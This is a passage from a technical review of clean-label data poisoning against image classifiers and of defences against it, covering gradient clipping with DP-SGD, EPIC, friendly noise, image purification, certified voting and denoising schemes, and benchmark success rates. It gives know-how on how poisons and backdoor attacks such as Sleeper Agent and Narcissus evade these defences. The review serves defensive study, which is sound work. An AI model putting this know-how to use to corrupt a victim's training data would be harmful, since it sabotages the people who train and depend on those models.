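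They proposed gradient shaping, which limits both differences. To do this, they used DP-SGD, a training method designed to protect the privacy of the people in a dataset. DP-SGD first shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, called the clipping norm:

ḡᵢ = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖ / C)

Here gᵢ is the gradient for example i. A gradient shorter than C stays the same, and a longer one keeps its direction but shrinks to length C. The method then averages the m clipped gradients in the batch, adds random noise z and updates the weights:

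θ ← θ − η[(1/m) Σᵢ ḡᵢ + z]

where η is the learning rate. The noise multiplier σ sets the size of the noise.

Clipping each example's gradient to length C limits the effect of a single poison, because no example can contribute more than C/m to the average over a batch of m examples. A poison whose gradient has length 7C loses six sevenths of its effect. But the limit applies to each example separately, so an attacker can make up for clipping by adding more poisons. Five poisons in a batch of 100 can together contribute up to 5C/100 if their gradients point the same way.

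Hong and colleagues saw this in their experiments. They trained each model on clean data and then trained it again on the same data with feature collision poisons added. They counted an attack as successful if the model misclassified the target at any point during the second stage, provided that overall accuracy did not fall much. With a single poison, clipping alone had these effects:

- For logistic regression on shopping records, attack success fell from 46.6% to 9.3%, with a relative loss of accuracy below 10%.
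- For a small network on pictures of clothing, it fell to 1.3%, with a relative loss of 4%.
- For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, it fell from 50% to 21%, but the network lost 48% of its accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, adding noise gave about the same protection with a relative loss of 15%, presumably because Hong and colleagues could clip less tightly.

Clipping didn't stop attackers who could use several poisons. On the shopping records, their success rate stayed above 94% at every clipping norm tested. Lowering the norm from 8 to 0.1 only raised the average number of poisons they needed from about one to about five.

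Adding noise during training makes it harder for several poisons to push the weights consistently in one direction. With enough noise, attack success on the shopping records fell to 7.1% for logistic regression and to zero for a small neural network. But the logistic regression model lost 75% of its accuracy, and the neural network lost 61%.

The noise harms training because the method adds the same amount throughout, while clean gradients shrink as the network learns. Late in training, the noise can be larger than the gradients. The problem is worse in large networks. If each of a million weights receives noise with standard deviation s, the noise vector has a length of about 1,000 times s, while clipping limits the averaged gradient to a length of C. Hong and colleagues suggest scaling the noise to the average gradient length in the previous pass through the data. They did not test this,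 and it would remove the method's privacy guarantee.

They found that pre-training with DP-SGD can protect a model even when the second stage of training is ordinary. On the shopping records, a single poison succeeded in 46.6% of cases when both stages were ordinary, 17.8% when only the second stage used DP-SGD, and 16.7% when only the first did. With several poisons, however, pre-training with DP-SGD left the success rate at 100%, though it raised the average number of poisons needed from 1.8 to 3.5.

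Some later tests of DP-SGD on image networks, such as those by Geiping and colleagues (2021) and Borgnia and colleagues (2021), clip the gradient of the whole batch rather than the gradient of each example. ResNet-18's batch-normalisation layers process the images in a batch together, which makes it difficult to obtain a separate gradient for each image. Clipping the whole batch shrinks clean and poisoned contributions by the same factor, so a poison that dominates the batch still dominates it afterwards. Poor results for this version are therefore only weak evidence against clipping each example.

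In the bullseye polytope comparison by Geiping and colleagues, DP-SGD at the highest noise level cut accuracy to 69.8%, and the attack still succeeded in 85% of trials. Borgnia and colleagues had more success with DP-SGD against gradient matching when models were trained from scratch. At their higher noise level, the attack success rate was 1% and accuracy was 81.6%. But when the attacker added similar noise while making the poisons, the success rate rose to 40%.

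### EPIC

EPIC, the filter that compares gradients during training, removes the images whose gradients are most isolated instead of shrinking every image's contribution. Yang and colleagues designed it after finding that only some poisons make an attack succeed, and they argue that these poisons become isolated. Each starts as a different ship photograph, and during training its gradient moves away from those of ordinary ships towards that of the mislabelled frog. The gradients take different paths, so for a time they differ from those of clean ships and from one another. Poisons that the attacker could not alter enough stay in large groups with other ships and do little harm.

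The network first trains on all the data for a warm-up period. EPIC then removes any medoid, or representative image, that has no other images assigned to it. The network trains for a few passes through the remaining images, then EPIC chooses new medoids and repeats the removal.

The medoids' gradients should together be as close as possible to those of the whole class. To choose the set of medoids S, the program tries to maximise

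F(S) = Σᵢ max_{j in S} (c₀ − ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖)

where gᵢ is the gradient of image i and c₀ is a constant at least as large as any distance between two gradients. The program adds one medoid at a time, always the one that increases F most. An isolated image is far from every existing medoid, so making it a medoid removes a large distance from the total. This is why isolated poisons tend to become medoids with no other images assigned to them. To save time, the program compares only the gradients with respect to the input of the last layer, not those of all the network's weights.

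EPIC doesn't need a clean pre-trained extractor, so it can be used when training from scratch. Yang and colleagues also tried removing the images with the highest loss or the lowest confidence, but this removed more clean images and missed many effective poisons.

Their main results on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 1%, were as follows:

| Attack | Setting | Sets of poisons | Attack success without → with EPIC | Accuracy without → with EPIC |
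|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | From scratch | 100 | 45% → 1% | 95.0% → 90.3% |
| Bullseye polytope | Linear transfer learning | 100 | 86% → 1% | 94.7% → 94.8% |
| Feature collision | Linear transfer learning | 20 | 40% → 0% | 94.7% → 94.8% |
| Bullseye polytope | End-to-end fine-tuning | 20 | 80% → 0% | 92.2% → 92.4% |

EPIC lowered accuracy only when the network was trained from scratch, and the size of the drop depended on the number of medoids. Raising the share of images used as medoids from 10% to 30% reduced gradient matching's success rate from 2.3% to 0.7%, but it also reduced accuracy from 92.5% to 87.1%.

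The gradient matching tests in the table used a perturbation bound of 8. With a bound of 16 and shorter training, the attack succeeded in 90% of 20 trials without a defence. EPIC reduced this to 10% when a tenth of the images were medoids and to zero when a fifth were. At the same bound, training against poisons matched these results but took much longer. In another comparison on the same hardware, with a bound of 8, training against poisons took about two hours and EPIC took about 20 minutes.

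The length of training also affects an attack's measured success rate. With a bound of 8, gradient matching succeeded in 25% of cases after 40 passes through the data and in 45% after 200. Many tests of slower defences use only 40 passes, so they may understate the threat to a network trained for longer.

Yang and colleagues describe an attacker who knows about EPIC, but their from-scratch tests on CIFAR-10 used published gradient matching poisons that weren't designed to evade it. They say an adaptive attacker would need groups of effective poisons with similar gradients. Under EPIC's removal rule, even a pair of poisons might survive if one became a medoid and the other was assigned to it. Yang and colleagues argue that making such groups would take too much computation, and that starting from similar photographs wouldn't be enough. They leave a more careful choice of photographs to future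 work.

### Friendly noise

In *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, the same three researchers (Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) developed another defence that keeps every image. They observed that an effective poison depends on precise pixel changes, so a small further change can alter its gradient enough to make it useless. The difficulty is disrupting the poisons without making clean images harder to learn from.

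For each training image xᵢ, their method looks for the largest change that barely affects the network's prediction. It minimises

D_KL(f(xᵢ + εᵢ) ‖ f(xᵢ)) − λ‖εᵢ‖

where f gives the network's class probabilities and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities for the changed image are from those for the original. The second term rewards larger changes, and λ sets the balance. No pixel may change by more than 16. The resulting change is the friendly noise.

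Training from scratch then works like this:

1. The network trains for five passes through the data with only random noise added to the images.
2. The program finds the friendly noise for each image, using the partly trained network, and stores it.
3. For the rest of training, each image receives its stored friendly noise plus new random noise every time the network uses it.

The noise must be added after the network has learned enough for its predictions to be a useful guide, but before the poisons take effect.

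Liu and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 20 sets of gradient matching poisons and a perturbation bound of 16. Attack success fell from 75% to zero, and accuracy fell from 93.5% to 91.5%. Training took 37 minutes, compared with four and a half hours for training against poisons, which also stopped every attack and reached 91.3% accuracy. Ordinary adversarial training let 60% of attacks succeed, so the strong result Peri and colleagues found in transfer learning did not hold in this test.

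It isn't clear how much friendly noise adds to the combined method. With friendly noise alone, at a limit of 32, the attack succeeded in 10% of trials. With uniform random noise alone, also at 32, the attack never succeeded, and accuracy was 91.6%, slightly above the combined method's 91.5%. Friendly noise did help when combined with two other kinds of random noise, which on their own reduced accuracy to about 89%.

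The defence was much weaker in linear transfer learning. The success rate of bullseye polytope fell from 100% to 35% and that of feature collision from 100% to 30%, while accuracy fell from 92% to 79%. This is probably because the feature extractor is frozen and can't learn to tolerate the noise, as a network trained from scratch can. The noise may therefore move clean images in feature space as well as the poisons.

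Liu and colleagues argue that random noise makes adaptive attacks impractical because an attacker can't prepare for every possible noise pattern. They tested this only with Sleeper Agent, the backdoor attack based on gradient matching. It succeeded in 21.5% of cases against the defence, and in about 31% when the attacker added similar noise while making the poisons. Each figure has a reported error of around 9 percentage points, so the test is too imprecise to show whether adaptation helps the attacker.

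## Purified images and certified limits

Purification replaces every training image with a rebuilt copy, whereas friendly noise adds noise to the original. A generative model that has learned what natural photographs look like rebuilds each image with the same content but, ideally, without the attacker's small pixel changes. The victim then trains on the copies as usual, though clean images also lose some detail in the process.

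### Rebuilding images from a codebook

Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues (2025), in *PUREVQ-GAN*, use a generator that has to describe each image with entries from a fixed list. For a CIFAR-10 image of 32 × 32 pixels, it works like this:

1. An encoder turns the image into an 8 × 8 grid, with a vector of 256 numbers at each of the 64 positions.
2. The generator replaces each vector with the closest of 512 stored vectors, called the codebook.
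3. A decoder turns the grid of codebook vectors back into an image.

The second step is meant to remove the poison. Suppose the vector at one position in a clean ship photograph is 2 units from the closest codebook entry and 6 units from the next closest. The attacker has to move the vector by at least 2 units to change which entry is closest. If the pixel changes are too small to do this at any of the 64 positions, the rebuilt image is identical to the one the generator would make from the clean photograph. Larger changes can switch some entries, but Branch and colleagues argue that the attacker can't control precisely which entries replace them.

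A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish real images from rebuilt ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Without the discriminator, the codebook still stopped the poisons, but the rebuilt images were blurry and the classifier's accuracy fell.

The generator can be trained without a clean dataset. Branch and colleagues trained it on the same poisoned CIFAR-10 images as the classifier, relying on the 99% that were clean to teach it what normal images look like. But training it still takes many images. The version used for the main results has 300 million parameters, so a victim with only 500 images would have to train it on other data.

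In tests with ResNet-18, neither gradient matching nor bullseye polytope ever succeeded. Accuracy was 92.8% against gradient matching and 91.4% against bullseye polytope. The paper's headline range of 91–95% also includes 94.6% accuracy against Narcissus, a backdoor attack that succeeded 1.64% of the time. Branch and colleagues don't give the number of trials. Their undefended results match those of an earlier study exactly, which suggests they used its 100 sets of gradient matching poisons and 50 sets of bullseye poisons. If so, the true success rates could plausibly be as high as 3% for gradient matching and 6% for bullseye polytope.

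The codebook's size mattered little for security. Even 64 entries reduced attack success to about zero, and a larger codebook mainly improved accuracy.

It is less clear why the method works so well. Choosing one of 512 entries takes 9 bits, so 64 positions hold 72 bytes, compared with 3,072 bytes for the original image. Yet Branch and colleagues report a typical error of less than about 2.6 on the 0–255 scale, which they call near-lossless. So few bytes could hardly describe an unfamiliar photograph that precisely, so the generator may have partly memorised its training images, in which case it might also reproduce some poisons. The defence also rebuilds test images, including the target, and the paper doesn't separate the effect of doing so from the effect of cleaning the training set.

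### Purifying in small steps

The earlier study, *PureGen* (Bhat, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), shares several authors with PureVQ-GAN. It purifies only the training images, using either of two generative models.

An energy-based model gives each image x a number G(x), its energy, which is low for natural-looking images. Poisoned images tended to have higher energy than clean ones. The program repeatedly makes a small change that lowers the energy and adds a little random noise:

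x ← x − s∇G(x) + √(2s) z

where s is the step size and z is fresh random noise. After about 150 steps, a poisoned image was closer to the original clean photograph than to its poisoned version. Many more steps would eventually erase the features that identify its class.

The alternative is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. The program adds noise to each training image in 75 steps, and the model removes it along with much of the poison. Diffusion models usually learn to remove up to 1,000 steps of noise so they can create images from noise alone. Bhat and colleagues trained theirs on only the first 250 steps, which made it worse at creating images but better at removing poisons.

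The table combines CIFAR-10 results from both studies. Each cell gives attack success, then accuracy. The gradient matching poisons had a perturbation bound of 8. The percentages in the last column imply about 100 trials.

| Defence | Gradient matching, from scratch | Bullseye polytope, end-to-end fine-tuning | Bullseye polytope, linear transfer, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% / 94.8% | 46% / 89.8% | 98% / 70.1% |
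| EPIC | 10% / 85.1% | 42% / 82.0% | 63% / 60.9% |
| Friendly noise | 0% / 91.2% | 8% / 87.8% | 19% / 60.9% |
| JPEG compression | 0% / 90.0% | 0% / 90.4% | 8% / 50.4% |
| PureGen, diffusion | 0% / 90.9% | 0% / 91.5% | 9% / 54.5% |
| PureGen, energy-based | 1% / 93.0% | 0% / 87.5% | 6% / 65.0% |
| PureVQ-GAN | 0% / 92.8% | 0% / 91.4% | – |

JPEG compression stopped every attack in the first two columns. In these tests, PureVQ-GAN therefore protected no better than JPEG, but its accuracy was 1 to 3 points higher.

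The purifiers did worse in linear transfer learning, where some white-box attacks succeeded and accuracy fell by 5 to 20 points. Accuracy may have fallen for the same reason as with friendly noise, because the frozen extractor can't adapt to the altered images. Branch and colleagues don't report this setting for PureVQ-GAN. JPEG and both PureGen models did much better against black-box bullseye attacks in linear transfer learning, cutting the success rate from 94% to zero.

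Branch and colleagues state that they trained PureVQ-GAN's generator in the same way as PureGen, but the data differed. Bhat and colleagues trained PureGen on about 70,000 ImageNet photographs from CINIC-10, which don't overlap with the CIFAR-10 images they purified. Branch and colleagues trained their generator on the images it later rebuilt, which may have improved PureVQ-GAN's accuracy.

Bhat and colleagues tested generators trained on images poisoned with Narcissus. The poisoning did little harm except with the energy-based model at a bound of 16, where attack success rose from 8.7% to 17.7%. More generally, purification often failed against large attacks. When Narcissus altered a tenth of the dataset at a bound of 16, it succeeded 69% of the time against the diffusion model and 54% of the time against the best combination of the two models.

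PureVQ-GAN's clearest advantage is speed. It rebuilds an image in one pass, which Branch and colleagues report is over 50 times faster than purifying in many steps. On Bhat and colleagues' hardware, purifying CIFAR-10 took about 15 minutes with the energy-based model and 70 with the diffusion model, in addition to about an hour to train the classifier. These times exclude training the generator, but a victim can reuse both the generator and the purified dataset.

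### A guarantee from noise and voting

Neither study tested an attack designed to get past the purifier, so such an attack might succeed. A certificate, by contrast, is a proof that no attack below a stated size can change the prediction for a particular test image.

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, combine purification with a certificate. Hong's earlier work on gradient shaping added noise to gradients, but this method adds it to the images:

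1. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to every training image.
2. Remove the noise with an existing diffusion model.
3. Train a network on the denoised images.
4. Repeat thousands of times with new noise, and give the test image the label that most of the networks choose.

The certificate comes from randomised smoothing, a method first used against evasion attacks. If most networks still agree after large random changes to the training set, a much smaller deliberate change can't reverse the vote. Let p be a cautious estimate of the share of networks that choose the winning label. If p is above one half, the label stays the same for any change to the training images smaller than

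R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, because p comes from a finite number of networks. It covers changes to pixels, but not new images or changed labels.

The guarantee covers only small changes because R limits the total change across the whole training set, treated as one long list of pixels. Suppose 90% of the networks classify the frog photograph as a frog and σ is 0.25. Then R is about 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, changing all 3,072 values of one CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 gives a total change of √3072 × 2/255, or 0.43, which exceeds the limit. Changing every value by 16/255 gives a total of 3.48 for one image and about 78 for 500 images.

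Even if 10,000 networks all agreed, the certified radius R would be about 3.2σ at 99.9% confidence. With σ as high as 1, that wouldn't cover a single image with every pixel value changed by 16. Hong and colleagues describe their guarantee as covering pixel changes of up to 2, but by this calculation that can be true only if the attacker alters far fewer than 500 images.

Obtaining the certificate also reduces accuracy and takes a lot of computation. Accuracy on clean test images fell from 92% to 58% as the noise increased. Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 networks with a fast method that took 15 seconds per network, or 1.7 days in total on one graphics processor. Their ordinary training took 30 minutes per network, so 10,000 networks would have taken about 208 days.

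Denoising works far better in practice than the certificate guarantees. Hong and colleagues also denoised the data and trained networks without the thousands of repetitions. They ran 100 attacks per setting on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisons and a bound of 16. In transfer learning, which they describe only as fine-tuning a pre-trained network, denoising with σ = 0.1 cut the success rate of the white-box bullseye polytope attack from 100% to zero, while accuracy fell from 93.5% to 93.3%. In training from scratch, the same σ cut the success rate of gradient matching from 65% to 9%, and accuracy fell from 92.3% to 86.5%. Raising σ to 0.25 cut the attack's success rate to 3%, but accuracy fell to 71.9%.

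The results depended on the dataset and the kind of perturbation. In the smaller transfer-learning benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, denoising at σ = 0.5 reduced bullseye polytope's success rate from 100% to 10%, but it also lowered accuracy from 69.4% to 55.8%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, bullseye polytope still succeeded every time at σ = 0.1. Hong and colleagues also tested a version of gradient matching that limits the total change to each image instead of the change to each pixel. Denoising at σ = 0.1 cut its success rate only from 71% to 54%.

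To recover some accuracy, Hong and colleagues suggest training for a few passes on the original, possibly poisoned images before switching to the denoised ones. They argue that the certificate still holds because it doesn't depend on how the network trains. That seems mistaken for this variant, because randomised smoothing needs the noise to cover everything the attacker can influence, and here the poisons affect the weights before any noise is added. Starting from weights trained on separate, trusted data would avoid this problem.

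### Splitting the data and voting

Deep partition aggregation, which Lin and colleagues tested on imbalanced data, gets its certificate by limiting how many networks each poison can affect. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training set into k parts, one for each voting network. They add up each image's pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder to choose its part. The assignment depends only on the image itself, so an attacker who adds one image can't move others into different parts.

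Adding or removing an image changes one part, so it changes at most one vote. Suppose 50 networks classify the frog photograph, with 33 voting for frog, 12 for ship and five for other classes. Frog leads ship by 21 votes, and each changed vote can reduce that lead by at most two, by moving from frog to ship. After ten such changes, frog still leads by 23 to 22. An eleventh would put ship ahead, so the photograph's certificate is ten.

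In general, if n_c is the number of votes for the winning class c, the certificate is

ρ = ⌊(n_c − max(n_d + t_d)) / 2⌋

where the maximum is over all other classes d, t_d is 1 if class d would win a tie against c and 0 otherwise, and the outer brackets mean rounding down. Unlike the diffusion certificate, this guarantee is certain and puts no limit on how much an image's pixels may change.

The certificate of ten covers ten added images but only five altered ones, because altering a ship's pixels can change their sum and move the image to a different part. One part then loses the original and another gains the poison, so two votes can change. If the attacker could only alter images, and not add, remove or reorder them, the victim could assign images to parts by their position in the dataset. Each altered ship would then affect only one vote, and the certificate would cover ten altered ships.

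These are Levine and Feizi's results for several datasets. The fourth column gives the number of training images that can be added or removed with at least half of the test images still classified correctly.

| Dataset | Parts | Training images per part | Certificate for half the test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 448 | 95.9% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 509 | 93.4% |
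| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 5 | 55.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | None | 44.5% |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 20 | 89.2% |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 4 | 55.9% |

A certificate of nine covers four altered images, while the usual CIFAR-10 benchmark lets the attacker alter 500. Certifying against 500 altered images would require a lead of about 2,000 votes, and therefore at least 2,000 parts averaging at most 25 images each. With only 1,000 parts, fewer than half the test images received a correct label, so no certificate could cover half of them.

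Other methods change which data each network trains on or how the networks vote. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) lists several, including bagging, which trains each network on a random sample and gives a probabilistic guarantee. Hong and colleagues tested run-off election, a later voting method, with 250 networks trained from scratch. The gradient matching attack succeeded in 10% of trials, and accuracy was 70.2%.

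### Small datasets and small classes

A large certificate requires many voting networks, but each network also needs enough images in its part of the dataset to learn the task. Splitting the traffic-sign dataset, which has 43 classes, into 50 parts leaves about 18 images per class in each part, and splitting it into 100 leaves about nine. Going from 50 to 100 networks cut the certificate from 20 to 4 because the individual networks became much less accurate.

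The fine-tuning set from the frog example is smaller still, with only 500 images. Protecting against its five altered ships requires a lead of about 20 votes, and therefore at least 20 parts. With exactly 20 parts, each would have 25 images and the vote would have to be unanimous.

With 50 parts, each would hold only ten images, an average of one per class. If the assignment is effectively random, the chance that a part contains no frogs is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, so about 18 of the 50 networks would have no frog images to learn from.

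The problem is worse for small classes. If the training set has only ten frogs, at most ten of the 50 parts contain one. Even if all ten of those networks vote correctly, the other 40 votes are divided among nine classes, so at least one class gets five. The frog's lead therefore can't exceed five, which is enough to guarantee the result against at most two added images or one altered image. Copying the frogs worked for Deep k-NN but wouldn't help here, because identical copies have the same pixel sum and go to the same part. Spreading copies of every image across the parts would spread the poisons too.

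A trusted feature extractor might ease the shortage, since each part's data would then train only a last layer. Levine and Feizi's results for a related method suggest how much this could help. They learned features from all the CIFAR-10 images without labels, then trained a linear layer for each of 1,000 parts, with 50 labelled images per part. The individual classifiers averaged 75.8% accuracy, compared with 23.2% for whole networks trained on parts of the same size. The certificate for this method covers only changed labels, because the extractor learns from every image, including any with poisoned pixels. But in linear transfer learning, the extractor comes from clean data outside the poisoned set, so the ordinary voting guarantee would apply to the last layers.

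*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how much poison any learning method can withstand. If the conjecture is right, deep partition aggregation comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided that its networks use the most data-efficient learning method available. The voting scheme would then leave little room for improvement, so better certificates would have to come mainly from making each network accurate with less data.

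### Comparing a clean network with a suspect one

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) offers a guarantee about detecting an attack rather than withstanding it. Its conformal separability test compares a network trained on data known to be clean with one trained on suspect data.

For a given test image, each network produces a set of plausible labels. It gives every label y a p-value, which is low if the image with that label looks unusual compared with reference examples, and keeps the labels whose p-values exceed a threshold ε. If the two sets have no label in common, the test flags the image. This is the same as calculating

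max_y min(p_clean(x, y), p_suspect(x, y))

and flagging the image x if the result is no higher than ε.

For example, suppose the clean network gives the frog photograph p-values of 0.80 for "frog" and 0.02 for "ship", while the suspect network gives it 0.05 and 0.70. The smaller of the two networks' p-values is 0.05 for "frog" and 0.02 for "ship". If these are the only plausible labels, the result is the larger of these, 0.05, which is below the threshold of 0.15, so the test flags the image. If the suspect network's p-value for "frog" were 0.20, both networks' sets would include "frog" and the test would miss the attack, even though the suspect network would still classify the frog as a ship.

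The proof avoids this case by defining an effective attack as one where the clean network rejects the attacker's label at the chosen threshold and the poisoned network accepts only that label. The sets of labels the two networks accept then can't overlap, so detection follows almost directly from the definition. The guarantee doesn't cover an attack that changes the network's top prediction but leaves the true label among those it accepts.

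Esfandiari and colleagues also prove that if the two datasets are independent and the order of the examples in each carries no information, the chance of an empty overlap is at most 1 − (1 − ε)². At a threshold of ε = 0.15, that allows false alarms on up to 28% of images. The usual poisoning experiment creates the suspect dataset by altering a few images in the clean one, so the two aren't independent and the bound doesn't strictly apply.

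The measured results were better than the bound. Esfandiari and colleagues trained 100 pairs of clean and poisoned networks on CIFAR-10, using gradient matching to alter 1.1% of the images. The attack succeeded in 35% of the tests. At a threshold of 0.15, the detector missed 9% of attacks and raised false alarms 3% of the time. They estimate that the detector would reduce the attack's success rate to 3.5%.

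The victim can catch a targeted attack only by running the test on the target image itself, so the alarm may not come until that image reaches the deployed system. The test also doesn't identify which training images are poisons. The victim needs enough trusted data to train the clean network, and Esfandiari and colleagues don't know the minimum amount. The test is therefore best suited to checking later versions of a dataset once known to be clean. The researchers' formal definition covers attackers who alter existing examples, but not those who add new ones.

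## The attacks when the whole network is trained

In one CIFAR-10 benchmark without defences, the bullseye polytope attack succeeded in 85% of trials against a frozen feature extractor that the attacker had copied, but in only about 2% against networks trained from scratch. A defence's results therefore mean little without the attack's success rate against undefended networks in the same setting, because the attack might have failed anyway.

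### How the feature space moves

In the earlier triangle example, the three poisons are altered ships at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) in feature space, and the frog photograph is between them at (0, 0). Any last layer that fits the poisons also classifies the frog as a ship. Suppose the victim trains all the layers, and the network learns to move the poisons three units to the right, to where the other ships are. The poisons are now at (4, 0), (3, 1) and (2, −1), and the frog, still at (0, 0), is outside the triangle. A last layer with w = (1, 0) and b = −1.5 gives the poisons scores of 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 and the frog a score of −1.5, so it fits every poison and still classifies the frog correctly.

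The frog may not stay where it was, because training on a poison changes weights that the network also uses for the frog. Let s(x) be the ship score minus the frog score for image x, ignoring the other classes. One training step of size α on a poison p changes the score of the frog photograph t by about

α(1 − q) ∇s(t) · ∇s(p)

where q is the probability of "ship" that the network gives the poison, and ∇s is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights the victim trains. If only the last layer trains, the dot product is φ(t) · φ(p) + 1, so it is large when the poison's features match the frog's. If every layer trains, the product gains terms from the earlier layers, which can be small or negative even when the final features match. The earlier layers also help to fit the poison, so q soon approaches 1 and the last layer has little reason to change.

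When Shafahi and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of AlexNet with one poison in the data, the poison returned to its own class in feature space and the target stayed in its true class. They concluded that the attack had exploited flaws in the early layers, and that training on the correctly labelled poison had repaired those flaws.

### End-to-end fine-tuning

With about 50 watermarked poisons, feature collision can still work when the victim fine-tunes every layer. Shafahi and colleagues got bird photographs classified as dogs in about 60% of 30 trials, using watermarks of 30% opacity. When the targets were randomly chosen aeroplanes and the poisons were made from frogs, the success rate was 53%. Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 trials and had success rates of 80% for aeroplanes and frogs, and 92% for random pairs of classes. They fine-tuned for 20 epochs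 instead of ten, which may explain part of the difference.

The convex polytope attack almost always fails in this setting if the poisons surround the target only in the final feature space. Aghakhani and colleagues put its success rate below 5%. In the original tests by Zhu and colleagues, it never succeeded against ResNet-50, although the attacker's substitute networks included that architecture. It succeeded most often against ResNet-18, which was not among the substitutes. Zhu and colleagues suggest that networks that generalise better can learn to tell the poisons from the target.

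Building the poisons using features from several layers restored much of the attack's strength. Zhu and colleagues reasoned that a classifier using features from an earlier layer generalises less well, which makes it easier to separate the target from its own class. Fooling the network at several depths also has a similar effect to using more varied substitutes. With 12 substitutes and a perturbation bound of 25.5, the multi-layer attack succeeded more than 60% of the time against each of the four grey-box architectures. It still rarely worked against GoogLeNet, whose design differs more from the substitutes'.

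When Aghakhani and colleagues attacked 50 frog photographs on eight victim networks, bullseye polytope's average success rate was 18.25 percentage points higher than this multi-layer version's. The gain rose to 26.75 points when they made the poisons by averaging each one's features over three random dropout patterns. In linear transfer learning, the dropout version gained only about 7 points. Centring the target may therefore matter more when training changes the feature space.

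The multi-layer attacks also worked when the fine-tuning data came from a different source than the pre-training data. Aghakhani and colleagues took networks pre-trained on CIFAR-10, fine-tuned them on a collection of car photographs and targeted one photograph of a car. Bullseye polytope succeeded 51% of the time and convex polytope 34%.

These polytope results come from fine-tuning with a small learning rate, so they don't show what would happen if the victim retrained the layers more aggressively.

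### A common benchmark

The original tests of the attacks used different networks, datasets and perturbation bounds, so Schwarzschild and colleagues tested six attacks under the same rules. Every attack had a perturbation bound of 8 and the same randomly chosen targets and base classes. The victims used random crops and flips, as most do in practice. The table gives attack success rates.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, white-box transfer | CIFAR-10, black-box transfer | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, white-box transfer | TinyImageNet, black-box transfer | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
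|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.33% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.67% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.33% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | – | – | 26% | – | – | 32% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.67% | 3% | 0.5% | 0% |

"Transfer" here means linear transfer learning. (An appendix gives lower CIFAR-10 transfer rates for some attacks, including 16% for feature collision and 24% for convex polytope in the white-box setting.)

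Each CIFAR-10 result is based on 100 trials per victim architecture. The from-scratch column shows the average over three architectures, so feature collision succeeded in four of 300 trials, convex polytope in two, bullseye polytope in seven and gradient matching in 78. The attacker made all the poisons on a ResNet-18. Gradient matching succeeded in 45% of trials when the victim also used ResNet-18, 25% with MobileNetV2 and 8% with VGG11.

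### Why transfer rates are higher

Training the whole network is only part of the reason bullseye polytope's success rate fell from 85% to 2.33%. The attacker also loses access to the victim's exact extractor, which is available in the white-box test but can't be when the victim has yet to train one. Aghakhani and colleagues added a grey-box test to the benchmark, in which the victim used a frozen ResNet-18 with different weights. Bullseye polytope then succeeded 10% of the time, convex polytope 7% and feature collision 6%. Most of bullseye polytope's drop therefore appears even with a frozen extractor, once the attacker no longer knows its weights.

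The from-scratch test also uses 20 times as many images and poisons as the transfer test. When Schwarzschild and colleagues ran the white-box transfer test at the larger size, convex polytope's success rate fell from 33% to 4%, while feature collision's fell only from 22% to 18%. For convex polytope, the larger dataset alone could explain most of the difference between the two settings.

Black-box success rates are low partly because the attacker uses only one substitute network. When Schwarzschild and colleagues made feature collision poisons using several architectures instead of one, black-box success in transfer learning rose from 7% to 19.5% with 50 poisons, and from 17% to 69% with 250. But the dataset had only 250 images per class, so an attacker using 250 poisons had altered every image in the base class.

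The 44% for bullseye polytope on TinyImageNet is an exception to the pattern. Bullseye succeeded in 11 of 25 trials, against eight for gradient matching, so the benchmark doesn't show that bullseye is the stronger attack there. But the gap between 44% and 2.33% is too large to be chance. One possible reason is that the 250 poisons made up half of a TinyImageNet class, compared with a tenth of a class on CIFAR-10. The victim network also always had the same architecture as the attacker's, VGG16.

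Later results count against the first explanation. Xu and colleagues also trained VGG16 from scratch on TinyImageNet but used only 50 poisons, a tenth of a class. Bullseye polytope's average success rate was still between 34% and 75%, depending on the group of targets and the attacker's label. Another possible explanation is that TinyImageNet is hard to classify. In the benchmark, VGG16 classified only about 59% of its test images correctly, compared with 95% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, so more of the targets may already have been close to another class.

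### How much the test design matters

Schwarzschild and colleagues also recreated the original feature collision and convex polytope experiments and changed one part of each at a time. The feature collision experiment used end-to-end fine-tuning with 50 poisons, and the convex polytope experiment used linear transfer learning with five. In both, the attacker had the victim's pre-trained network. The table shows attack success over 100 trials.

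| Change to the experiment | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% |
| Crops and flips in pre-training, Adam optimiser | 42% | 37% |
| Crops and flips in pre-training, SGD optimiser | 51% | 19% (12% in the appendix) |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% (already used) |
| Perturbation bound of 8 | 7% | 80% |
| Pre-training on CIFAR-100 | 16% | 100% |
| Different architecture from the attacker's | 4% | 16% |
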